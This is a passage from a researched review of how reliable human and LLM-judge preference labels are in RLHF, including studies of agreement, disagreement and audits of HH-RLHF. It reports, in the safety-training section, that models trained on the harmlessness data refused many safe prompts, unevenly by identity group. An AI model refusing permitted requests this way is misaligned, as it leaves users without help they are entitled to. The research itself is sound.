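The margin also distorts the scores. If the true gap is 1 and every label on the pair carries a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a score difference of about 1.65. The ranking is still right, but the difference no longer equals the log-odds that a labeller would prefer the chosen response. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward differences determines how far the model moves from its starting version despite the penalty for doing so.

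Developers who collect ratings can use the difference between two responses' ratings as the margin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of ratings of 5 and 2, for a margin of 3. It also reports that most developers ignore the strength of a preference and keep only its direction, and that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale.

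Strength labels can mix the size of a difference with the labeller's confidence. Two excellent essays may be almost equal in quality. In a pair of proofs, one may be valid and the other invalid, but a labeller who can't follow them will be unsure which is better. On Meta's scale, both pairs get the lowest grade and a margin of 0. Strength labels are then a poor guide to which pairs are close, and a builder who filters by them may discard pairs that an expert could label easily.

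### Ratings or direct comparison

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a way to test whether labels derived from separate ratings, like those in UltraFeedback, match those from direct comparison. The test converts the two ratings into a verdict (response 1, response 2 or equal) and counts how often it agrees with a direct comparison of the same pair. The two methods can conflict because a five-point scale can't record small differences. A labeller may give both responses a 4 and still prefer one when they appear side by side.

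Dsouza and Kovatchev ran such a test on 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Thirty-three students each rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, compared the same responses directly. Two students labelled each item. The researchers explained the task in a one-hour session but deliberately did not define "quality".

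| Verdicts compared | Same verdict | Opposite verdicts | Only one is a tie | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both using ratings | 54% | 14% | 32% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both comparing directly | 59% | 19% | 22% | 0.40 |
| One person, ratings against direct comparison | 60% | 12% | 28% | 0.50 |

A student's ratings and direct comparison gave different verdicts on 40% of pairs, but most of these differences were between a tie and a preference. The two formats favoured opposite responses in only 12% of cases. Someone building a dataset who discards ties would therefore keep a different set of pairs under each format, but the pairs kept under both would mostly have the same labels.

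Comparisons were no more reliable than ratings, although expected reliability is the usual reason for collecting them. With ratings, two people preferred opposite responses less often, but more often only one of them had a tie, and kappa was almost the same. This doesn't refute Zhao's point that few people could defend a score of 7.3 over 8.1, because the ratings used a five-point scale, which doesn't require such precision.

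Dsouza and Kovatchev draw a stronger conclusion, that the two formats measure different things. Their evidence is that the most disputed items in one format were rarely the most disputed in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. But unrelated sets of those sizes would overlap by about 0.11, and chance affects which close pairs come out as disputed. The table supports this doubt, since a student's verdicts in the two formats matched about as often as two different students' verdicts in the same format. If many pairs are close, labels will vary between occasions even in the same format. Only a repeat of the same format with the same students could separate this variation from an effect of the format.

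They also found that removing the items with the largest disagreements raised kappa for the ratings themselves from 0.48 to 0.70, and presented this as a way to get high-quality data. Removing those items largely guarantees higher agreement among the rest, so the rise does not show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

### One question or two

Suppose a user asks for something risky, and one response gives full instructions while the other declines. The first is more helpful by a gap of 2, and the second is safer by a gap of 2. If the developer asks about helpfulness and safety separately, two labellers will agree 79% of the time on each question. Now suppose the developer asks only which response is better overall. Half the labellers give helpfulness a weight of three quarters and safety one quarter, and the other half do the reverse. The first group favours the instructions by an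 overall gap of 1, and the second favours the refusal by the same amount. Two labellers drawn at random will then agree half the time, as they would if the responses were tied.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed more when helpfulness and safety were separate questions, at 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% with a single question. If both labels were equally common, the kappas would be about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels themselves, and approved at least 90% of them with separate questions and fewer than 80% with the single question. The higher approval matters under extension, where the researchers' view is the standard. It is less relevant if the labels are supposed to show how the public weighs safety against helpfulness, since separate questions don't ask annotators to weigh the two.

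*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides separate labels for helpfulness and harm, as well as a single label that combines them, for the same responses. Models trained on the separate labels were clearly more helpful and less harmful than models trained on the single label. But the training method also differed, so the gain could come from the labels, the method or both. The separate labels were used to train two models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and the language model was then trained to be helpful within a limit on harm. With the single label, the language model was trained on one overall score.

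Anthropic separated the two qualities differently, by having workers judge each conversation on either helpfulness or harmfulness. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two resulting datasets did much worse than chance on the other, as we would expect if the more helpful response to a harmful request is usually the more harmful one. Merging the datasets without regard to the prompts would give opposite labels to similar kinds of response, although they found that models trained on the mixture could learn when each standard applied.

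Coyne recommends taking separation further by using different labellers for each quality and different rules for combining their labels. For a medicine's dose, the developer would want labellers who know the answer. For offensiveness it would want a sample of the community, and for tone it could impose its own taste. Someone must still decide how much each quality counts. With separate labels, the developer can make that decision openly during training and change it later, whereas a single overall label leaves it to each labeller.

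### The rubric given to an LLM judge

An LLM judge's instructions are a written prompt that readers can inspect. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) prints two such prompts. In the first, the judge decides whether a single response is harmful, using a list of what to look for: offensive or discriminatory content, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and immodest or careless advice on sensitive matters. In the second, the judge sees two answers to a Reddit question and picks the one readers are more likely to upvote. The judge is also told that people often upvote what is helpful and relevant, or interesting and entertaining.

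These prompts would produce different labels for many pairs. A judge could prefer an amusing answer with a careless remark about medication under the upvote prompt, but call it harmful under the harm prompt. The upvote prompt accepts only 1 or 2, so the judge must choose even when the responses are close. The harm prompt allows only yes or no for each response, so two harmless responses get the same verdict however much they differ otherwise. To rank them, the builder would have to use the probabilities that the judge gives to "yes" and "no".

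A rubric can also be a list of principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model draws one principle at random each time it compares two responses. When the principles favour different responses, the label depends on which principle is drawn. If five principles favour one response and one favours the other, a draw from those six will produce the minority label about 17% of the time. The labels will therefore be inconsistent even if the judge applies every principle correctly.

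### When human labels contradict a list of principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict and what people chose when the principles did not. They used human labels for 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid racism and sexism" and "avoid professional advice", came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered public input on how an AI should behave. For each pair and principle, they used GPT-4o to judge which response adhered better, if either did. They presented the responses in both orders and excluded the cases where the order changed the answer (0.7% in HH-RLHF and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF).

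They then sorted the pairs into three groups. In a conflict, at least one principle favours one response and at least one favours the other. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In the remaining pairs, which they call indifference, no principle favours either response. Conflicts made up 15 to 20% of pairs.

For the consensus pairs, they counted the labels that went against the principles. They also counted how often the preferences of reward models and language models went against them, leaving out pairs on which a model had no preference.

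| Source of the label | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, one overall label | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, asked about helpfulness | – | 20.0% |
| People, asked about safety | – | 14.0% |
| Two reward models trained on these labels | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

In the first row for HH-RLHF, the label records how workers answered the question they were given about harm. Buyl and colleagues call a label arbitrary when it goes against the consensus, and conclude that labellers have too much discretion and often use it without following a principle.

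For each pair of principles, the researchers counted how often the human label agreed with each one when the two conflicted. They then fitted a priority score to the counts, as chess ratings are fitted to game results. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest. No principle prevailed in every conflict. The ranking fits a task in which people looked for the more harmful response.

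They also compared these priorities with those of models by measuring the share of principle pairs that two labellers rank in opposite order. The two reward models differed from people on 14 to 21% of pairs, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed on about 35% in HH-RLHF and under 26% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Replacing people with an LLM judge would therefore change which principles take priority when they conflict, even if the judge had the same list of principles.

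The word "arbitrary" is harder to defend, because the labellers never saw the 21 principles, and several of these have little to do with harm. In one pair printed in the paper, a user says that inequality is just how America works. Five principles, including respect for human rights, favour a response that discusses unequal opportunity. "Avoid professional advice" favours the other response, apparently because it only asks a question back, so the pair counts as a conflict. If the five principles had favoured neither response, "Avoid professional advice" alone would have decided the consensus, and a labeller who chose the first response when asked about harm would have been counted as arbitrary.

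In PKU-SafeRLHF, all rows use the same pairs and principles, but the human labels went against the consensus in 20.0% of cases when the question was about helpfulness and 14.0% when it was about safety. The rate was higher for helpfulness because that question matches the list of principles less well, not because people judged it more carelessly.

The reference is also a model's opinion, and the paper reports no human check of GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o's own overall preferences almost never contradict the consensus, but this shows only that it is consistent with itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the consensus in 9.3% of HH-RLHF cases. If GPT-4o's consensus were wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the labellers' errors, the labellers' error rate would be about 24% rather than 28.9%. If the consensus were wrong in 20% of cases, their error rate would be about 15%.

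Much of what Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary seems to be regular enough for a reward model to learn, as it would be if the labellers had applied a different standard from GPT-4o's. Random errors on close pairs could explain the human figures alone, since a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the worse response 28.9% of the time at a gap of 0.9, and 14.4% at a gap of 1.8. But random errors mostly cancel in training, so a reward model trained on labels that varied randomly around GPT-4o's standard should rarely contradict the consensus. The two reward models contradicted it nearly as often as the people did. Some of these contradictions must be the models' own mistakes, since they matched only about 75% of the human labels on HH-RLHF.

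The finding about conflicts depends less on how the labellers behaved. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) points out that when principles conflict or favour neither response, nobody can derive the label from them. Something else, such as an annotator's judgement, a tie-breaking rule or a method of combining votes, has to decide the label, and the finished label does not record which.

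Buyl and colleagues explain that adding annotation principles leaves fewer pairs without guidance but creates more conflicts between principles, while narrowing the principles reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs to which none applies. Choosing more distinct responses also creates more conflicts, because when responses differ in more ways, the principles are more likely to favor different ones.

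## How often do labellers agree, and what lies behind their disagreement?

The agreement rates that papers quote most often come from two OpenAI projects. Contractors comparing responses for Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT agreed on 73% of pairs, and labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts for an earlier project agreed on 76%. Newer studies report similar or lower rates. Experts comparing long research reports for Lv and colleagues agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Students relabelling part of HH-RLHF for Dsouza and Kovatchev agreed on only 59%, but they could also call a tie, which makes two people less likely to agree by chance.

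### Three ways to get 75%

Very different datasets can produce an agreement rate of about 75%. Every pair might have a moderate gap of about 1.8. Or half the pairs might be so easy that everyone agrees, and the other half so close that each label is a coin flip. Or half might be easy, while the rest split people into two equal groups that firmly prefer different responses. The table shows what a developer would see in each case, assuming that nobody remembers an earlier label.

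| Dataset | Two people agree | One person repeats their own label | Four people split two against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a gap of 1.8 | 75% | 75% | 9% |
| Half easy pairs, half coin flips | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| Half easy pairs, half with two firm camps | 75% | 100% | 19% |

Kappa is 0.5 in all three cases, but the developer should respond differently to each. If all the gaps are moderate, a majority of five labellers will pick the better response about 98% of the time, so collecting more labels solves the problem. If some pairs are coin flips, more labels will only confirm that the two responses are about equally good, and the developer may as well drop those pairs. If the labellers fall into two camps, the majority label depends on which camp happened to supply more of them.

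Collecting four labels per pair would show whether the gaps are all moderate. To tell whether labellers are choosing at random or belong to groups with consistent but opposing preferences, the developer has to ask the same people again.

### Consistency on close pairs

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a repeat labelling test. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. They chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them labelled 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

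| First label | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People therefore repeated their own choice about as often as different people agree in other studies. Some of the remaining 32% may be mild changes of mind, because a repeat label of "about the same" counts as a change even though it isn't a reversal. Near-identical responses probably don't explain the changes, because an LLM had screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 that differed most in content drawn from the participant's memories. People can evidently be unsure which of two quite different answers they prefer.

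The sample is small. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true overall rate could lie between about 57% and 78%, and the range is probably wider because only ten people took part. The difference between "much" and "slightly" is in the direction the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. The researchers nevertheless relied on it when they restricted their reward-model experiments to pairs labelled "much better".

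LLM judges also do worse on close pairs. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's summarisation data, in which labellers recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. They drew 500 pairs at each of four confidence levels and had Llama 3.3 70B label them. The lower the human confidence, the less often the model's label matched the human one. Low confidence here seems to reflect a small gap between the summaries, rather than a labeller's poor understanding of the texts, which can also cause it. A separate large reward model also gave the two summaries more similar scores when confidence was low.

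Some of this fall in accuracy comes from errors in the human labels. If the human label on a close pair is right 60% of the time, a judge that finds the better summary 90% of the time will match the label only 58% of the time, and even a perfect judge will match it only 60% of the time. The experiment shows that people and the judge agree less on close pairs, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors.

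Lin and colleagues then trained reward models on pairs in order of difficulty, starting with pairs for which they had prompted a model to write one good and one bad response. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model matched 89% of the human labels on summaries, compared with 82% for one trained on randomly sampled pairs with judge labels. The 89% is surprisingly high, because if two people agree on 76% of pairs, no model can match more than about 86% of individual labels, whatever the mix of easy and close pairs. The test pairs were therefore probably easier than the pairs used to measure the 76% agreement, although both sets came from OpenAI's summarisation work.

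### Trained staff, the public and GPT-4

Labellers may also disagree because they differ in training. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared people hired from the general public with educated staff who had had several rounds of annotation training. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese language model, to prompts that included mathematics, logic, tables and general knowledge. They could prefer either response or call the two equal.

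The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, only one group called a tie. For pairs labelled better or worse, Yan and colleagues also report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite verdicts. The other 16.5% must be pairs that only one group called a tie, so the groups agreed on about 92% of the pairs where both picked a winner.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, by contrast, gave opposite judgements in 19% of direct comparisons. Many of Yan and colleagues' prompts had answers that a labeller could check, while the students judged dialogues about helpfulness and harm without a definition of quality. The difference is more likely due to the subject matter than to the labellers' training.

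Yan and colleagues give no agreement rate within either group, so their study can't show what training contributes. If two trained annotators also agree on 70% of pairs, the public's labels are as good as theirs, but if they agree on 90%, the public's labels are clearly worse or follow a different standard.

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 label 85 pairs. It agreed with the trained staff on 64% and with the public on 44%. They present the 64% as a drop from the 70% agreement between staff and public, but they had chosen these 85 pairs with a focus on cases where those two groups disagreed. It is fairer to compare agreement within the same 85 pairs. The staff differed from GPT-4 on 36% of them and from both GPT-4 and the public on 9%, so the two human groups agreed with each other but not with GPT-4 on the other 27%. All three agreed on another 35% to 44%. The staff therefore agreed with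 the public on between 62% and 71% of these pairs, close to their 64% agreement with GPT-4. This range also suggests that the selection was less skewed towards disputed pairs than the paper's description implies.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examines the disputed pairs. The researchers obtained and released the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and marked a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference in ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

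A pair counts as divergent if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so its users would have seen less disagreement than there was among the annotators.

Leaving ties aside, four people who share one standard will disagree on about 40% of pairs with a gap of 2, so the 39% is not by itself evidence that people hold different values. Disagreements are harder to attribute to chance when one person significantly prefers one response and another significantly prefers the other. This happened in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

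To find the causes of disagreement, the researchers developed ten categories from 100 divergent pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then categorised 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
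| Style: format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator mistakes. In one example, the prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists many factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. People could plausibly prefer either. Even disagreements in the errors category aren't always due to carelessness, since two people may both notice a mistake and disagree about how much it matters.

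However, these causes are the researchers' own interpretations, and the study doesn't categorise pairs on which people agreed. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in length and format. If 38% of the undisputed pairs also differed noticeably in length, the same figure among disputed pairs would not be evidence that length differences cause disagreement. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (kappa 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

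### What reward models and judges do with disputed pairs

If disputed pairs were simply close in quality, a reward model should give their responses similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* tests this with reward models based on Llama 3 8B and with two larger published ones. The measure is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a disputed pair has a smaller score difference than an undisputed one. All the ordinary reward models had AUROCs between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than random guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label made almost no difference.

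This result fits the explanation that disputed responses differ in ways that matter to people. For example, a reward model trained on many pairs may learn that annotators prefer detailed answers on average. It will then score the long answer about necklaces clearly higher, although people were divided on it. To predict a score difference near zero, the model would have to recognise the prompts on which the usual preference for detail does not hold. Training it to output a single score does not directly reward it for representing that division.

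The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the full spread of annotators' labels to predict a mean and a variance for each response's score. A large variance means that people are likely to judge the response differently. A difference between two responses' scores counts as a tie if it is within 0.5 of zero, a slight preference up to 1.5 and a significant preference beyond that, and the model calculates the probability of each label. On MultiPref, its AUROC for identifying disputed pairs was 61.5%, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels, and it predicted individual preferences equally well (66.4% against 66.3%). The improvement shows that disputes are partly predictable from the text, but 61.5% is too low to identify disputed pairs reliably.

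Labels from an LLM judge hide these disputes even more thoroughly. On MultiPref, a judge that could call ties picked a winner in 73.8% of divergent pairs, almost the same share as in pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). When people were divided between a response that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both responses refused, the judge preferred one that encouraged the user to seek professional help over one that didn't in 77% of comparisons. A dataset labelled by this judge would look consistent partly because the judge repeatedly favours the same kinds of response.

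### Are the labels preferences at all?

Both the noise view and the taste view assume that each labeller has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many don't. They draw on survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People answer to be cooperative, even when they have no opinion. Psychologists have also found that people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

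Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer from labellers. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the labeller makes up on the spot. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a labeller misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons between clearly better and worse responses probably record genuine preferences, and direct their argument mainly at judgements about values, harm and unfamiliar questions.

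Their evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale, not from choices between two responses. They found 44 cases in the PRISM conversations in which someone had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and 9% as artifacts. They judged only one case to be a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled.

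These percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends heavily on the subject. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they saw no reason for a preference. They also report that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings for similar content (20%) differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 involved identical response texts, and people may have good reasons to score different responses differently. Someone who scores more generously on one day would also count as inconsistent, even if they always ranked the same two responses the same way.

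A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for ways to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

However, the wordings may not be equivalent. One researcher decided which prompts meant the same thing. Only one of the reactor prompts mentions "ignoring alarms", and its average rating was 15 points higher. Random instability would not shift the average that much, so annotators seem to have reacted similarly to the wording. On the least technical pair, about bank executives' education, only 5% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

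### The flipped majority labels

Removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance expected for random groups of that annotator's ratings. They counted a high ratio as inconsistent. This measure does not use repeated ratings.

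People who distinguish between prompts score worse on this measure. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 100 has no variance within the theme and so looks perfectly consistent, while someone who gives a request for prevention advice 10 and a request for methods 95 looks inconsistent, although they might repeat both ratings exactly a week later. More lenient people also tended to look less consistent, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating. The half with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so selecting that half favours stricter people and increases the number of prompts called harmful.

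To count the reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, with ratings above 50 counting as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the "consistent" half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the "inconsistent" half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% matches the 17 reversals if the test covered about 91 prompts. If it covered 150, those 17 would be 11%, and the two counts together would be close to 18.6%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. The test also has no baseline drawn from a random half of the annotators. It shows that majority labels depend on who votes, but not that the discarded votes carried no information.

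### Evidence that separates unstable answers from stable differences

The opposing view is that disagreement is information developers should keep. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement in language processing, and describes a shift from recovering one true label to predicting how different people will label. It cites evidence that some differences are systematic. What people find offensive is related to their moral values, what they call toxic is related to their political and racial attitudes, and members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics. Demographic groups explain much less of the disagreement in tasks such as judging whether two words are similar, and adding demographic information to a model may not improve it much.

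Xu and Jurgens also cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Both views therefore have some support, and the practical question is how much of a dataset's disagreement each explains.

Repeated labels can answer this. For a given pair, let pᵢ be the probability that person i chooses the first response. If people label independently each time, then

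agreement with oneself − agreement with another person = 2 × the variance of pᵢ between people.

If everyone has the same probability of choosing a given response, the variance between people is zero and they agree with themselves no more often than with others. If half always choose one response and half always choose the other, the variance reaches its maximum of 1/4, and people agree with themselves 50 percentage points more often than with others. If two people agree on 70% of pairs and each repeats their own label on 80%, then 20 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement come from people changing their own labels and 10 from stable differences between people.

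We can't use the memory study to compare how often labellers agree with themselves and with each other, because each participant labelled answers based on their own memories and nobody else judged the same pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's data come closest to allowing this comparison. Their students agreed with themselves across two formats about as often as they agreed with each other in one. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from unstable individual judgments, but the change of format may have hidden some stable differences between students.

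A developer could collect better evidence cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If annotators agree with themselves around 75% of the time, this would measure self-agreement across the whole project to within about 4 percentage points. The 15 to 20 repeats they recommend per person are too few to judge individuals, because even 20 leave an uncertainty of about 19 points either way.

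Repeats cannot show whether two labellers disagree because they interpret the question differently or because they hold different values. If one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive", each will label consistently but they will disagree with each other. The developer has to ask them how they understood the question. If clearer instructions remove the disagreement, the wording caused it. If both understand the question in the same way and still choose differently, the disagreement is genuine.

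## What have audits of published datasets found?

Most published datasets contain only one label for each pair, while studies of disagreement collect several. An auditor therefore has to compare that label with something else, and the share of labels that look wrong depends heavily on what it is compared with.

### How auditors check a dataset

The simplest way to audit a dataset is to read a sample and sort it into categories. This reveals faults that comparing labels would miss, such as pairs in which both responses are useless. But it is slow, and another reader might sort the same responses differently.

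Relabelling means asking new people to compare the same two responses. If a new label contradicts the published one, either could be wrong, so auditors learn more when several people label each pair and explain their choices. It also helps to let them answer that both responses are bad.

An auditor can check every pair in a large dataset with little effort by counting how often a reward model trained on other data gives the chosen response the higher score. Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but not of biases they all share. The count also doesn't show whether the labeller or the model was wrong when they disagree.

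Automatic error detection needs no outside reference. A program such as Cleanlab trains a classifier on part of the dataset, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags those that differ from a confident prediction. This finds labels that don't fit the pattern of the others. If most labellers share a bias, that bias is part of the pattern, and the program may flag the few labels without it.

### The responses in HH-RLHF

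Many audits concern HH-RLHF. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports that developers have trained more than 200 models on it. The study also surveys 100 prominent papers that cite the work behind the dataset. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset to compare training methods or cited the work as background.

For the main part of the audit, the auditors read a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations in the harmlessness part of the dataset and sorted them into three categories. Only 11.8% were acceptable, with the model declining for safety reasons or explaining what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer, for example because it produced nonsense, repeated the question or asked what the user meant. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, because the model did what the user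 asked or expressed harmful views about a group of people.

A second annotation matched the first on about 70% of 400 conversations (kappa = 0.50). The shares of the three categories hardly changed, so they are more reliable than the category assigned to any single conversation.

A harmful response can be the correct choice if the other one was worse, so the 43.7% is not a rate of wrong labels. Chehbouni and colleagues assume the rejected responses were worse, but they classified only the chosen ones, so their figures don't show how often the rejected response was better. Some conversations may also count as harmful because of an earlier turn, since workers continued each conversation with the more harmful response.

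If we assume that workers always picked an acceptable response when they had one, we can use the 11.8% to estimate how often the models wrote one. If the two responses to a prompt were independent and each was acceptable with probability p, then 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.118, so p is about 6%. If the two responses were always both acceptable or both unacceptable, p would be 11.8%. In either case, 88% of the pairs contained no acceptable response, so no worker could have produced a good example from them.

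The prompts also have faults. Crowdworkers were given no definition of harm, so some asked about violent crime, while others asked whether time flows only forwards or what one would write while eating alphabet soup. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part.

### The effect on safety training

To see what models learn from this material, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three older models without extensive safety training. They trained one version of each model on the helpfulness part alone and another on the whole dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe ones that a model might refuse because of a single word.

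Adding the harmlessness part raised refusals of unsafe prompts from at most 1.4% to between 44% and 63%. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. The increase was uneven across groups of people. On safe prompts about discrimination, GPT-2 refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans, but 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older".

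The researchers then removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for GPT-2 and from 26.0% to 21.4% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell for all three. The smaller dataset could explain some of these changes, because the researchers did not test removing the same number of random pairs. For GPT-2, at least, refusals of safe prompts fell proportionally more than refusals of unsafe ones, as we would expect if the model had learned to associate certain groups with harm.

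Some of the apparent safety also reflects the model's inability to answer. After training on the whole dataset, GPT-2 produced the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, often in sentences about not understanding the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have counted some of these failures as refusals.

The training method probably made this worse, because each model learned to imitate the chosen responses, including their faults, before DPO. Without a run that skips the imitation step, we can't tell how much of the damage came from the preference labels.

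### Eight reward models against one label

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight reward models, selected for their high accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. For each pair, they counted how many of the eight scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

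| Models that agree with the label | Helpfulness part | Harmlessness part | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows add up to 25.8%, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that over a quarter of the dataset is of doubtful reliability. Random variation on close pairs could produce a figure this large. At s = 1, even attentive labellers pick the worse of two samples from one model in slightly more than a quarter of pairs, so the committee would contradict about that many labels even if its majority were always right.

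The committee disagrees with the labels much more often in the harmlessness part. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which both responses are bad, which fits the results of reading the chosen responses. The workers and the reward models may also have applied different standards. Workers judged only harm in this part, whereas a reward model that scores general quality may rate an informative but riskier answer above a vague one.

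### Relabelling the disputed pairs

To find out why labels and models disagreed, the researchers drew 40 pairs from each row of the table and had three annotators relabel them. The annotators could answer that both responses were good or both bad, and they explained each choice. As in the original project, they had no strict definition of "better".

In one pair that all eight models ranked against the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking to the dog to find out what it needs, and the rejected one recommends a dog bed and toys, so the label looks like a mistake. In a pair with low agreement, the user asks for the smallest breed of dog. Neither response answers the question, since one says it doesn't know and the other asks whether the user has a particular type in mind.

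Yeh and colleagues sorted the problems they found into six sources:

- a clear mistake in the original label;
- a subjective question, such as a request for travel recommendations without any information about the traveller;
- different criteria, for example whether a direct answer is better than a question back;
- different thresholds, where people see the same flaw but disagree about how serious it is;
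- harmful suggestions in both responses;
- false or irrelevant content in both responses.

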